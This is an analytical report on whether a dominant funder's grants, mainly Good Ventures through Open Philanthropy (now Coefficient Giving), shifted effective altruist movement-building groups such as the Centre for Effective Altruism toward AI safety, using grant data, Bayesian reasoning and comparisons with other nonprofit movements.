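# Funder concentration and the shift of effective altruist organizations toward AI

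## The funder, the organizations and the question of influence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and acts on the answer. It grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people who can prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do so. In the late 2000s two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, began bringing that idea to a wider public. By 2018, when Marc Gunther profiled the movement's largest funder in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, EA had more than 300 chapters around the world, many on college campuses, and at least half a dozen charities of its own.

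Most donors choose a problem because it touches them, but effective altruists treat the choice as a research question. They call the problems they choose to support cause areas, such as malaria, factory farming and the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They usually judge a problem by its importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how far more money would help). Someone who applies these criteria honestly may have to change causes when the facts change. Members of the movement are supposed to be ready for this, so a change of cause is not suspicious in itself.

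Movement building is the work of recruiting, advising and connecting people, as distinct from working on a problem directly. Career advisers and conference organizers have to decide which cause areas to present to newcomers, and over the past decade many movement-building organizations have made AI their main subject. Most of the money for movement building came from one foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which also ranked AI among its top priorities. The organizations may have shifted toward AI because of the funding, or they and the funder may have reached the same view from the same evidence. The explanation could also differ from one organization to the next.

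### Who owns the money and who decides

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In *Our Story*, they describe an early conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that searches for the most cost-effective charities, as a turning point. Good Ventures and GiveWell then began a joint project to look for opportunities beyond direct aid. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, citing its aim of working for many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had begun working with other donors in earnest in 2024, but for most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient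 Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

Good Ventures employs no full-time staff. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, including $155 million for charities and projects that GiveWell had picked. It funded only about $4 million that year in areas of its own interest.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. A staff investigator identifies a possible grantee, talks to its people and asks senior colleagues whether they are interested. If they are, the investigator researches the case, typically for one to three months, and asks for around 20 hours of the grantee's time. Senior staff then decide whether to approve the grant conditionally. If they do, the recommendation goes to the body that legally holds the money, which can still decline. That body may be the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity that keeps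 a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends gifts). After payment, the investigator checks in with most grantees, often every six months. A grantee seeking renewal goes through a new investigation near the end of the grant.

The donors can decline grants that have been conditionally approved, but over 99.5% of these grants have received money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. This figure is a poor measure of the donors' influence, because staff have little reason to recommend grants they know the donors will not fund. Any grants ruled out this way are not counted. The donors have also openly overruled the staff's preferences. When the foundation left a handful of smaller areas in 2024, Good Ventures described the decision as "made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy".

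Donors and advisers overlap. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz sits on its board. In the early years, Tuna and Karnofsky, who was then executive director, both had to approve every recommendation. Open Philanthropy described a rule in 2017 under which the two had to understand and support at least half of each program officer's grants. For up to 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. Officers could make the last 10% at their own discretion, subject to basic checks. A grantee therefore dealt mainly with one program officer, who had a good deal of freedom and worked for a few people whose general views were public.

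Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its giving for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems safe and secure, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Global health is receiving far more. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced new commitments that bring the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. So the funder has not given up its other causes for AI, but most of its movement-building grants came from a team concerned with global catastrophic risks (GCR), events that could endanger billions of people, above all from advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

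Other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, as its chief executive reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), and roughly a fifth in 2025. Berger concluded that it was becoming wrong to picture Open Philanthropy as a single funder making decisions from the top. That is reasonable for the portfolio as a whole, but the outside money probably matters less for movement building, since most of it went toward global health, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025.

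Moskovitz also has a personal stake in the AI industry as one of the earliest investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a November 2026 *New York Times* report that put the expected value of the investment in the billions. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. If the proceeds reach Good Ventures, an AI company's success will increase the budget that funds many AI safety groups.

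### How a grantee comes to share its funder's priorities

A charity and its main funder may both rank AI first without the money having changed anyone's mind. The simplest explanation is that the funder chose a charity that already agreed with it. Open Philanthropy said that the grants it found most compelling included those to people or groups that seemed especially competent "and/or aligned with our values" and that had a reasonable idea but too little money. A grant to a charity that already agrees with the funder increases how much the charity can do without changing its opinion.

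If a funder repeats that choice for ten years, though, a whole field can change even if no organization in it does. Groups that the funder favors hire people and become prominent, while others stay small or close. Farm animal welfare is a well-documented example. Before Open Philanthropy arrived, the American animal protection movement spent no more than $25 million a year on farm animals. From late 2015 to 2018, the funder gave $47 million to 50 nonprofits in 24 countries. One of them, the Humane League, had fewer than a dozen paid staff and spent less than $1 million a year. After $5 million in grants, it expected to employ 75 people and spend more than $7 million. Gunther concluded in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the money steered the movement toward welfare reforms for chicken and fish, and away from vegan advocacy and farm sanctuaries. The grants could have had this large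 an influence without changing any vegan campaigner's mind.

AI safety has grown in a similar way. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that students affiliated with a Stanford initiative ran as a side project. The program became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort under that name had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

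An organization's wish to have its grant renewed is closer to what people usually mean by influence. An organization with one main funder and a payroll to meet has an obvious reason to propose work the funder likes, even without being told to. Open Philanthropy noted early on that many of its grants began when people in a field brought it projects that matched its interests, and that this made it keen to publicize those interests. Clear priorities save applicants much wasted effort, but applicants can also see from them what kind of organization to become to get funded.

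Dependence on a funder can affect what people say as well as what they do. The founder of one nonprofit told Gunther that he disliked Open Philanthropy's spending on the distant future and cared more about children dying of diarrhea now. He asked Gunther not to print his name because he hoped to work with Open Philanthropy. He had evidently not changed his mind, but anyone who judged opinion by signed statements would have missed his view.

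A funder can also write its priorities into the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* requires a grantee with a restricted grant to return any money unspent at the end of the project or ask for an extension, and to raise any significant change of program with its program officer. A charity with a restricted grant for AI courses will therefore run them whatever its staff think of the subject. General support leaves the choice to the charity, at least until the grant is up for renewal. In his 2026 letter, Berger warned his own organization against the habit of slotting grantees into a funder's vision "almost like subcontractors".

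Deference is harder to classify. It means adopting a funder's view because the funder seems well informed, which is often sensible, since a large grantmaker sees hundreds of proposals and employs researchers to compare causes. But the funder's opinion already has great influence through its grants, so an organization that also changes its own beliefs to match counts that opinion twice. People who change their work to get a grant also have a strong motive to convince themselves that the new work is the most important. If they succeed, they will sincerely report that they judged the matter on its merits.

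The remaining explanation is common exposure, since funder and grantees read the same papers, go to the same conferences and watch the same AI systems improve. Some of the best evidence that this can be enough to change priorities comes from the funder itself. Tuna said in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and she did not fully feel the urgency of AI safety. She changed her mind through watching AI progress accumulate and trusting the colleagues closest to it. Berger had spent most of his time at the organization on global health and wellbeing, and was at first skeptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected very capable AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had.

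Neither of them had a grant to renew, yet both moved toward AI, as the grantees did. Persuasion can evidently produce this shift without financial pressure. It is unclear how much they were persuaded by events and how much by colleagues, since both had worked for years beside people who already ranked AI near the top of their priorities.

### Why a pivot alone proves little

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that 80% of organizations would pivot to AI on the evidence alone, and that 90% would do so under pressure from a funder. An observer who does not know whether a particular organization was under pressure sees it pivot. By Bayes' rule, the odds that there was pressure change as follows:

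odds after = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.80) = odds before × 1.125

If the observer put the chance of pressure at 50% before the pivot, the chance after it is about 53%. The estimate barely changes because the pivot was likely with or without pressure.

Several pivots together are still only modest evidence of pressure. If six pivots were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.125, for a total of about 2.03, which would move even odds to a 67% chance that pressure was at work across the group. They would not be independent, though, because organizations in one movement read the same arguments and copy each other. An organization that stays put is more informative than one that pivots. 10% would stay put under pressure and 20% without it, so one such case halves the odds of pressure.

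The example also separates the question of whether there was pressure from the question of whether it made a difference. If every organization that would pivot on the evidence would also pivot under pressure, then 80 of every 90 pivots under pressure would have happened anyway. The funder could have pressured all of these organizations and changed the decisions of only one in nine.

This inference depends on how persuasive the evidence was at the time of the pivot, which has changed over the years. Suppose that in some earlier year, when AI systems were much weaker, only 20% of organizations following the evidence would have pivoted, compared with 60% of those under pressure (these numbers are also invented). A pivot in that year would triple the odds that the organization was under pressure. Early pivots therefore deserve more suspicion than late ones, unless the organization moved before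 its funder did.

### Five tests

Distinguishing the two situations requires evidence that would look clearly different in each. Five questions help find such evidence, some more than others, and the following sections apply all five to each case.

- Who moved first? If an organization ranked AI first before the funder did, or before it had any of the funder's money, pressure is a poor explanation. The reverse order proves less, because the funder may simply have noticed the evidence sooner. Grantees can also move early in anticipation: in January 2018 Karnofsky announced that more than half of Open Philanthropy's available capital would probably go to improving the long-term future. For the movement as a whole the order is close to a tie. Dylan Matthews of *Vox* came back from an effective altruism conference in 2015 reporting that the subject was more and more AI, and Open Philanthropy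 began funding AI safety in the same year.

- What share of income was at stake? An organization that gets a tenth of its budget from a funder can afford to disagree. One that gets nine tenths may have to dismiss most of its staff if it does. GiveWell has kept the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures for its operations to 20% of its operating expenses, which is a useful benchmark for an organization that takes the risk seriously.

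- What did the leaders say? Reasons that they gave at the time, especially in internal documents or at some cost to themselves, are worth more than reasons they gave afterward. An admission that funding mattered weighs more than a denial, since nobody gains much by making it. Silence is worth very little, as Gunther's anonymous founder shows.

- What did similar organizations with other funders do? If they pivoted as often and at about the same time, Good Ventures' money was not necessary. The comparison is only as good as the match, and the other funders may have had a taste for AI of their own.

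- What changed when the money changed? This is the best of the tests and the hardest to apply, because funders rarely reverse themselves. Suppose a funder drops AI, and suppose 40% of the organizations that had pivoted under pressure would then go back to their old work, against 5% of those that had pivoted on the evidence. One organization that goes back multiplies the odds of pressure by eight. A cut can mislead, however, if it forces an organization to abandon work that its staff still believe in.

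### Studies of other nonprofits

The main framework for studying how organizations depend on their funders is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that outsiders can control an organization to the extent that they control something it needs. This control is stronger when the resource is more important to the organization, when the holder has more discretion over who gets it and for what, and when there are fewer alternative suppliers. A movement-building charity that depends on Good Ventures grants scores high on all three conditions, because the grants pay its salaries, a private foundation can choose whom to fund, and few other donors of that size care about building this movement.

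Pfeffer and Salancik thought that managers try to limit a supplier's control by looking for other suppliers, building up reserves or making their organizations hard to replace. Funders also depend on grantees. Coefficient Giving has more money than before but is short of grantmakers' time, and it wants organizations that can absorb large sums, so a grantee that can spend several million dollars well has some bargaining power. The theory is useful for identifying where pressure is likely, but showing whether pressure changed a particular decision requires evidence about that decision.

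Research on revenue concentration provides limited evidence about effective altruism. The standard measure is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each source's share of income, so a nonprofit with a single source scores 1 and one with four equal sources scores 0.25. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, 2019) pooled 296 estimates from 40 studies and found that nonprofits with more diverse revenue were in only slightly better financial health. It did not measure how funding affects the choice of mission. Studies in this field also mostly count types of revenue, such as donations, government grants and fees, rather than individual funders, so a charity with ten thousand small donors and a charity with one billionaire donor can both score 1.

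The closest precedent is foundation funding of the American civil rights movement. In *Channeling Black Insurgency*, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) compared records of foundation grants to the movement from the 1950s to 1980 with records of protest over the same years. Protest came first, which counts against the idea that wealthy patrons created the movement. But foundations gave mainly to moderate groups and to professional organizations with paid staff, and these grew in importance relative to groups that relied on mass protest. Jenkins and Eckert called this effect channeling. They did not find that patrons had bought the movement off, or that patronage was the main reason for its decline.

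That is selection combined with the growth of favored groups, as in farm animal welfare. A researcher who only asked each group whether it had changed its mind would have missed this pattern. The comparison has one large weakness, which is that the civil rights movement had churches, dues-paying members and volunteers that no foundation could take away. Most effective altruist movement-building organizations have much less independent support, so the same kind of patronage could have changed them more.

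## Movement-building grants through the global catastrophic risks program

Until 2016, most effective altruist organizations relied on volunteers and on individual donors, many of whom worked in finance or technology. Good Ventures supported GiveWell in those years, but until September 2016 Open Philanthropy made no sizable grant to a group that promoted effective altruism itself. By 2020, one team at Open Philanthropy was supplying more than two-thirds of known movement-building funding.

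### From a part-time job to a program

The first grants were small. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1 million for Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity, and $1.4 million for the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, which teach reasoning skills. It recommended about $11 million in 2016 for work on risks from AI. Karnofsky made effective altruism one of the funder's focus areas for 2017 but did not expect much growth. He planned grants to the career adviser 80,000 Hours and to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. He thought that after those grants the funder would have covered most of the major opportunities.

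Nick Beckstead managed these grants part-time while working on AI. He had been a trustee of CEA since 2014. In 2017 CEA put him in charge of two of its new EA Funds, which pool gifts from individual donors, partly because a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would know which funding gaps it was going to leave. Until he stepped down from the funds in July 2018, he was advising the largest donor while also choosing grants for many of the small ones.

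Claire Zabel took over the program in early 2019, and three colleagues joined her over the next two years. The program committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, according to Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). By early 2022, when she wrote the update, it had already committed more than $65 million for that year. The program served longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. In practice this mostly meant reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse.

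At first the team mainly assessed existing organizations. As it grew more confident in them, and as more money became available for longtermist causes, it spent less time on assessment and more on creating programs, such as undergraduate scholarships and grants for new university courses. Zabel came to see committed people's time as scarcer than money and accepted higher costs to save it. The shift toward creating programs gave the funder more influence over what kind of work took place, because applicants to these programs start from the funder's idea instead of pitching their own.

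The team also took over most of the funding for university groups. Until May 2021, CEA was the main funder of paid work on university, city and national effective altruism groups. It then narrowed its scope, and the EA Infrastructure Fund began to support groups that CEA no longer covered. Zabel's team took over funding for most university groups from CEA in April 2022 and from the Infrastructure Fund that August. It spent roughly $3 million on fellowships for student organizers that year, while CEA had probably spent $500,000 to $2 million in 2021.

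The source of the money changed little, because CEA had drawn most of its income from Open Philanthropy. But organizers now dealt directly with a team whose job was to find people for longtermist work, and they had few other sources of funding. Probably fewer than ten groups anywhere had received money from private donors.

### A separate program for health and animals

For almost six years the program had no counterpart in the global health and wellbeing (GHW) portfolio. In early 2022, Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to start one, with at least $10 million to spend in the first year. It said that the existing program judged grants "through the lens of longtermism", and that many projects in the movement did not fit that focus but would meet the GHW standard. Open Philanthropy had already supported a few of these, including Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities. The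 new program would not reduce longtermist funding, and the two programs could share the cost of grants that were strong by both standards. Robinson (2022) announced James Snowden's appointment that July in *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)*.

The split follows from how Open Philanthropy divides its budget. In 2017, Karnofsky described the task as allocating money among worldviews that give different weight to people alive today, animals and global catastrophes. The grantmakers for each portfolio then look for the best grants by that portfolio's standard. This is a sensible way to handle deep moral uncertainty, but it left nobody responsible for considering what would be good for effective altruism as a whole.

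Both teams gave a similar reason for the difference in size. Zabel thought a shortage of suitable people was holding back most longtermist projects. On the health side, Melanie Basnak and James Snowden (2025) wrote in *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers Program* that money was a bigger constraint than talent. Health charities could use far more money cost-effectively than they were getting, so the GHW program concentrated on fundraising. Of the $28 million it had committed in 37 grants by March 2025, about 71% went to groups that raise money for effective charities and 13% to groups that help people with their careers.

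A funder with no interest in influencing the movement's opinions could still have put most of its community-building money into catastrophic risks, simply because it believed that field was short of people while other fields were short of money. The effect on CEA or a student group would have been the same as if the funder had wanted to influence opinions.

### New names, and the funds in 2026

The longtermist program used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". By August 2024 its staff signed as the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. Open Philanthropy said the renamed program aimed to "increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and help them succeed, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. It hoped to find future "partners, critics, and grantees". The new name is a better description of how the team chose its grants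 than the old one, which suggested a program for effective altruism with a longtermist slant.

Also in August 2024, Eli Rose and Asya Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited proposals for courses, fellowships, events, groups and media about AI. It defined transformative AI as AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Rose and Bergal wanted projects that brought new people into the field, supported those already there or improved public discussion, including discussion of AI's possible benefits. They suggested, for example, a documentary series with thoughtful cases for and against the danger of scheming AI systems. A second call, from Coefficient Giving, was titled *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*. The two calls replaced a single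 2021 call for outreach projects, so AI now had its own call while effective altruism shared one with other subjects.

In early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Zabel had already named recruitment for AI safety research as an area where the team might spend tens of millions of dollars more. She also worried that too many newcomers would adopt effective altruist beliefs without being able to criticize them, which suggests that the funder did not want deference.

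When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its program areas into funds that several donors could support. Three of them now share most of the movement-building work:

- *Navigating Transformative AI* includes the call for AI capacity-building, which Coefficient Giving was still running in 2026.
- *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, under Eli Rose, takes what falls outside the AI and biosecurity funds. Its remit includes strengthening the effective altruism movement "and other networks directing talent and resources toward mitigating GCRs", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. The phrase "other networks" implies that effective altruism is itself such a network.
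- *Effective Giving & Careers* is the former GHW program.

The movement-building fund still relied on its old donor, Good Ventures, which it named as its only partner in March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)*.

The portfolios are also no longer neatly divided by subject. In June 2026, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) publicized a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving call for research, policy and field-building on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. A group working on AI can therefore apply to the health side, although that call concerns AI's effects on patients and the poor rather than global catastrophe.

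The catastrophic-risks team has become largely an AI team. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) described it as "mostly focused on AI" and one of three major teams working on AI risk at Coefficient Giving. It had 11 staff, a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The largest grantees Bergal listed included CEA and 80,000 Hours, as well as three organizations that work mainly on AI safety: MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and the Berkeley research center Constellation.

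### How the program values a general-purpose group

The catastrophic-risks program funds conferences and student groups for their contribution to work on catastrophic risks, though they may serve every cause in effective altruism. Zabel explained that her team sometimes supported projects without longtermist aims because they were valuable enough for movement building. In those cases, the team's motives might differ from those of the people doing the work.

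A hypothetical student group costs $60,000 a year and each year leads two members into AI safety and six into global health or animal welfare. The catastrophic-risks program funds the group for the AI safety careers, which cost $30,000 each. If the group dropped its other causes and led three members into AI safety, that cost would fall to $20,000. The group would look better to its funder even though it had changed three careers instead of eight.

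A funder concerned with every cause would prefer the specialized group only if it thought AI careers were worth much more than the others. If an AI safety career is worth *v* times as much as a career in health or animal welfare, the general group produces 2*v* + 6 units of value and the specialized group produces 3*v*, so specializing is better only if *v* is greater than 6. Many longtermists would accept a figure that high, though many people in global health would not. The catastrophic-risks program does not have to decide this, because the six other careers are outside its remit.

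The team's main evidence about its grantees has the same limit. In 2020 and 2023 it asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Bergal reported that 60% of the 329 respondents in 2023 named, without prompting, something the team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named CEA's EA Global conferences or their regional versions. Bergal warned that the team had recruited people ad hoc, partly through organizations it was assessing, and that respondents may have had the funder in mind when they answered.

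The choice of whom to survey matters more than these biases for judging the program's effect on the movement. The survey would not have included a student whom a university group persuaded to work on malaria, so a group could have sent dozens of people into global health without improving its score.

Even so, general effective altruist institutions did well on this narrow test. The 2023 answers mostly reflected influences from 2020 to 2022, when many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. At that time, a program focused only on catastrophic risks could support a broad conference without wanting it to change. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. If she is right, breadth has become less valuable to the program, and a general organization has more to gain from specializing than it did in 2020.

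### The program's share of the money

Vaidehi Agarwalla produced the most detailed count of movement-building money, using public grant records and private donors' figures from 2012 to mid-2023. In her corrected data, Open Philanthropy's longtermist team directed about $159 million of $290 million, or 55%. Without the roughly $12 million it gave to the EA Infrastructure Fund to distribute, its share was about 50%, and Open Philanthropy as a whole supplied 63% (Agarwalla, *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post*, 2023).

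She left out direct work on any cause, so she counted, for example, a shared office for AI safety researchers but not the research groups inside it. She counted part of the money given to organizations that built the movement only as a by-product, such as GiveWell and some research institutes.

The longtermist team's share varied a good deal from year to year:

| Year | Team's direct grants ($m) | All grants traced ($m) | Team's share | Commitments reported by Zabel ($m) |
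|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 46% | |
| 2017 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 53% | |
| 2018 | 14.8 | 31.1 | 48% | |
| 2019 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 52% | about 17 |
| 2020 | 13.8 | 19.9 | 69% | about 26 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 51.1 | 66% | about 60 |
| 2022 | 62.1 | 141.1 | 44% | over 65 by early in the year |

The team's share fell in 2022, even though its grants nearly doubled, because a second large donor had appeared. The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $43 million to movement building before FTX collapsed that November. Many recipients then held the money in reserve in case a court ordered them to return it. Without the Future Fund, the 2022 total is $98.1 million and the team's share is 63%.

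Pass-through grants raise the share further. In 2022 the team supplied $8.4 million of the EA Infrastructure Fund's income and $2.9 million of the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, another of the EA Funds. The grants these funds made are already in the yearly total under the funds' own names. Crediting the money to its original source therefore changes the team's share but not the total:

| What counts as the team's money in 2022 | Amount ($m) | Share with FTX | Share without FTX |
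|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | 62.1 | 44% | 63% |
| Plus money through the EA Infrastructure Fund | 70.5 | 50% | 72% |
| Plus money through the Long-Term Future Fund | 73.4 | 52% | 75% |

Which row to use depends on the question. The managers of the two funds chose the grants, so a student group with a grant from the Infrastructure Fund had persuaded someone outside Open Philanthropy. But most of these managers worked at organizations that got more than 70% of their budgets from Open Philanthropy. When the question is what would happen if Good Ventures stopped giving, pass-through money belongs with the rest of Good Ventures' money.

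Whether to count FTX as a funder in 2022 depends on the date. For most of the year, an organization that disagreed with Open Philanthropy could realistically hope for millions from another funder, but from November it could not. If all of Open Philanthropy's direct grants count as one source, the Herfindahl index for 2022 is about 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders. Excluding FTX raises it to 0.49, or about two equal funders, and also counting the pass-through money as Open Philanthropy's raises it to 0.64, or about 1.6.

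However, an organization could have avoided depending on Good Ventures in 2022 and still had no funder that cared more about malaria than about AI. The Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were also longtermist, as, broadly, was the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another large donor. Together with Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, they supplied $117 million that year, or 83% of the total.

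All these shares are uncertain. Agarwalla first put the team's share at about 65%, including the Infrastructure Fund money, and lowered it after private donors sent her their records and she added more health and animal organizations. She thought the true total for the whole period was probably $300–350 million. If it was $350 million and all the missing money came from other donors, the team's share would be 45%.

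The team's own figures, however, would raise its share for 2019 to 2021 from 64% to 77%. Zabel's commitments for those years total $103 million, compared with $56 million in Agarwalla's data. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because a commitment may cover several years of payments or include projects that Agarwalla discounted, but such a large gap suggests that public records missed a good deal of the team's money.

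Other estimates differ mainly in what they measure. William MacAskill's figure of about 70% covers all of Open Philanthropy rather than one team. It is compatible with Agarwalla's data, which put Open Philanthropy at 63% when the total includes FTX and about 74% when it doesn't.

Joel Tan's *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024) used a broader definition, counting research into which causes and charities are best, including grantmakers' internal spending on such research. It found $193 million for 2022, about twice Agarwalla's figure. This total excludes FTX, whose grants Tan considered more like loans because they might have to be repaid.

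Of the $419 million that Tan counted from 2021 to 2023, $274 million (65%) went to longtermist work, $67 million to global health and development, $53 million to work across causes and $25 million to animal welfare. Of the global health and development money, $51 million paid for research into priorities. In the category that includes general community building, events and student outreach, $153 million went to longtermist work and $3 million to global health. This comparison is more relevant than the overall split to organizations that might pivot.

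Newer figures give dollar amounts but not shares of total funding. Bergal's $150 million for 2025 is more than Agarwalla found from all funders together in 2022, when FTX was a funder. But much of the money now goes to specialist AI programs, so the total is a weaker measure than the older figures of how much general effective altruist groups depend on the team. The team's GHW counterpart had a normal budget of $10 million a year, plus an unspecified addition for 2025. It expected nearly three times its usual funds in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). If the catastrophic-risks team keeps giving at its 2025 rate, it will give roughly five times as much as the GHW team in 2026, compared with perhaps fifteen times as much at the GHW team's normal budget.

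### Does the imbalance reinforce itself?

Some critics within the movement think its dependence on catastrophic-risks funding reinforces itself. In their account, prominent institutions emphasize catastrophic risks because they get most of their money from a catastrophic-risks program. The community adopts the same emphasis, partly because members defer to the institutions and partly because people who care more about poverty or animals gradually leave. Health and animal funders then see less reason to pay for a general conference or website, so the institutions depend even more on the catastrophic-risks program.

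One of these critics imagined a center for medical studies that got 80% of its budget from people interested only in cardiology. The catastrophic-risks program provided roughly the same share of CEA's budget in 2023. The imagined center hires cardiologists, steers students toward cardiology and devotes a whole conference to it. The critic did not object to any of this, as long as the center did not claim to speak for medicine in general.

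A defender of the funder can answer that GHW staff may have found community building a poor use of money for their causes. The Against Malaria Foundation has handled hundreds of millions of dollars with a core team of about 13 people. A charity like that can spend another million dollars on bed nets but has little use for another hundred recruits. The timing also supports this reply. Open Philanthropy already spent little on community building for health in 2017, before the movement's focus shifted further toward catastrophic risks, so a feedback loop from that shift cannot explain the low funding. But nobody at Open Philanthropy had the job of making such grants before 2022, so the early neglect may not reflect a considered judgment.

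The reply and the loop can also both be true. Suppose a health funder will pay $300 for each conference attendee likely to work on its causes, and the organizers need $100,000 to run sessions on health and animals. With 500 such attendees, the funder offers $150,000 and the sessions go ahead. With only 200, the funder offers $60,000, the sessions stop, and fewer of these people come the next year. The funder judged the conference's value correctly both times, but its second decision still narrowed the conference. To refute the loop, the defender would have to show that general community building would be poor value for health even in a community that had never shifted.

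The GHW program's experience counts against that stronger claim. In 2025 Basnak and Snowden found more than $10 million of opportunities that they thought highly valuable but did not expect to be able to fund. They expected renewals to take about 65% of their budget through 2028, leaving about $3.5 million a year for anything new. So spending was limited by the budget as well as by a low opinion of the available projects.

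In 2026 the team held its first open call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers. It had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but it received 474. It awarded $13.1 million to 28 organizations, instead of the roughly $5 million it had planned, and Coefficient Giving concluded that it had systematically underestimated the size and quality of the field. Thirteen of the grants went to organizations that serve several causes. Many of the awards went to career advisers and fellowships with ties to effective altruism, but several of the strongest applicants came from well outside the movement, so more health funding for careers will not necessarily reach the institutions that the critics are worried about.

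Basnak and Snowden described the movement's shift toward catastrophic risks as a challenge for their program. They wrote that some people who worked on health or fundraising felt undervalued or suffered from bad press about the catastrophic-risks side. Basnak and Snowden responded by creating separate spaces within effective altruism, such as an annual meeting for leaders of fundraising groups. That fits the critics' account, because people with their own meeting have less need of the general one. But on that account, health funders would also give less as the movement shifts, whereas the GHW program has grown from nothing to perhaps $30 million a year. The loop is therefore more plausible for general institutions such as CEA than for the whole field.

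As a remedy, critics would prefer a funder that supports effective altruism for its own sake and pays for conferences and introductory material open to every cause. Skeptics doubt that such a funder would find general community building any more cost-effective than GHW staff have. The answer depends largely on whether a community that spans causes has benefits that neither existing program counts. If its members can compare causes and change their minds when the facts change, every portfolio benefits a little. Suppose that a $100,000 conference is worth $70,000 to each program. Neither should pay for it alone, but together they would gain $40,000. Open Philanthropy's rule on shared grants allows for such cases in principle, but it requires a strong case by both programs' standards, which a conference that is moderately useful to everyone may not have.

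## The Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the events and discussion spaces that effective altruists share, whatever cause they work on. If money from a catastrophic-risks program has narrowed what newcomers see, CEA is one of the most likely places to find the effect. Its leaders have also written unusually frankly about their main funder.

CEA's best-known program is EA Global, a series of conferences for people already committed to the movement. It also supports EAGx, a series of regional conferences run by local organizers. It funds and advises student and city groups, teaches introductory courses online, and runs the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One of its teams handles complaints about misconduct in the community. CEA has long been a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that was itself once called the Centre for Effective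 Altruism and also housed 80,000 Hours and several other organizations.

Ben West, then CEA's interim head, published its $31.4 million budget for 2023 in a fundraising post late that year. The budget allotted $15.4 million to events, $6.9 million to groups, and $2.2 million to the online team, which runs the forum. Spending was running about 20% below budget.

### Who pays for CEA

Open Philanthropy gave CEA $2.5 million in general support in 2017, before CEA came to depend on its funding. Most of CEA's other funders were individuals, and Open Philanthropy expected them to share its values fairly closely. It therefore worried less than usual that its grant would simply free their money for other uses.

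CEA soon grew far beyond the size that those individuals had supported. The table compares the general support grants listed by Open Philanthropy with CEA's spending, where CEA has reported it or reported enough to estimate it:

| Year | General support grants ($m) | CEA's spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.5 | |
| 2018 | 2.7 | |
| 2019 | 4.5 | |
| 2020 | 4.1 | |
| 2021 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 2022 | 26.0 | about 30 |
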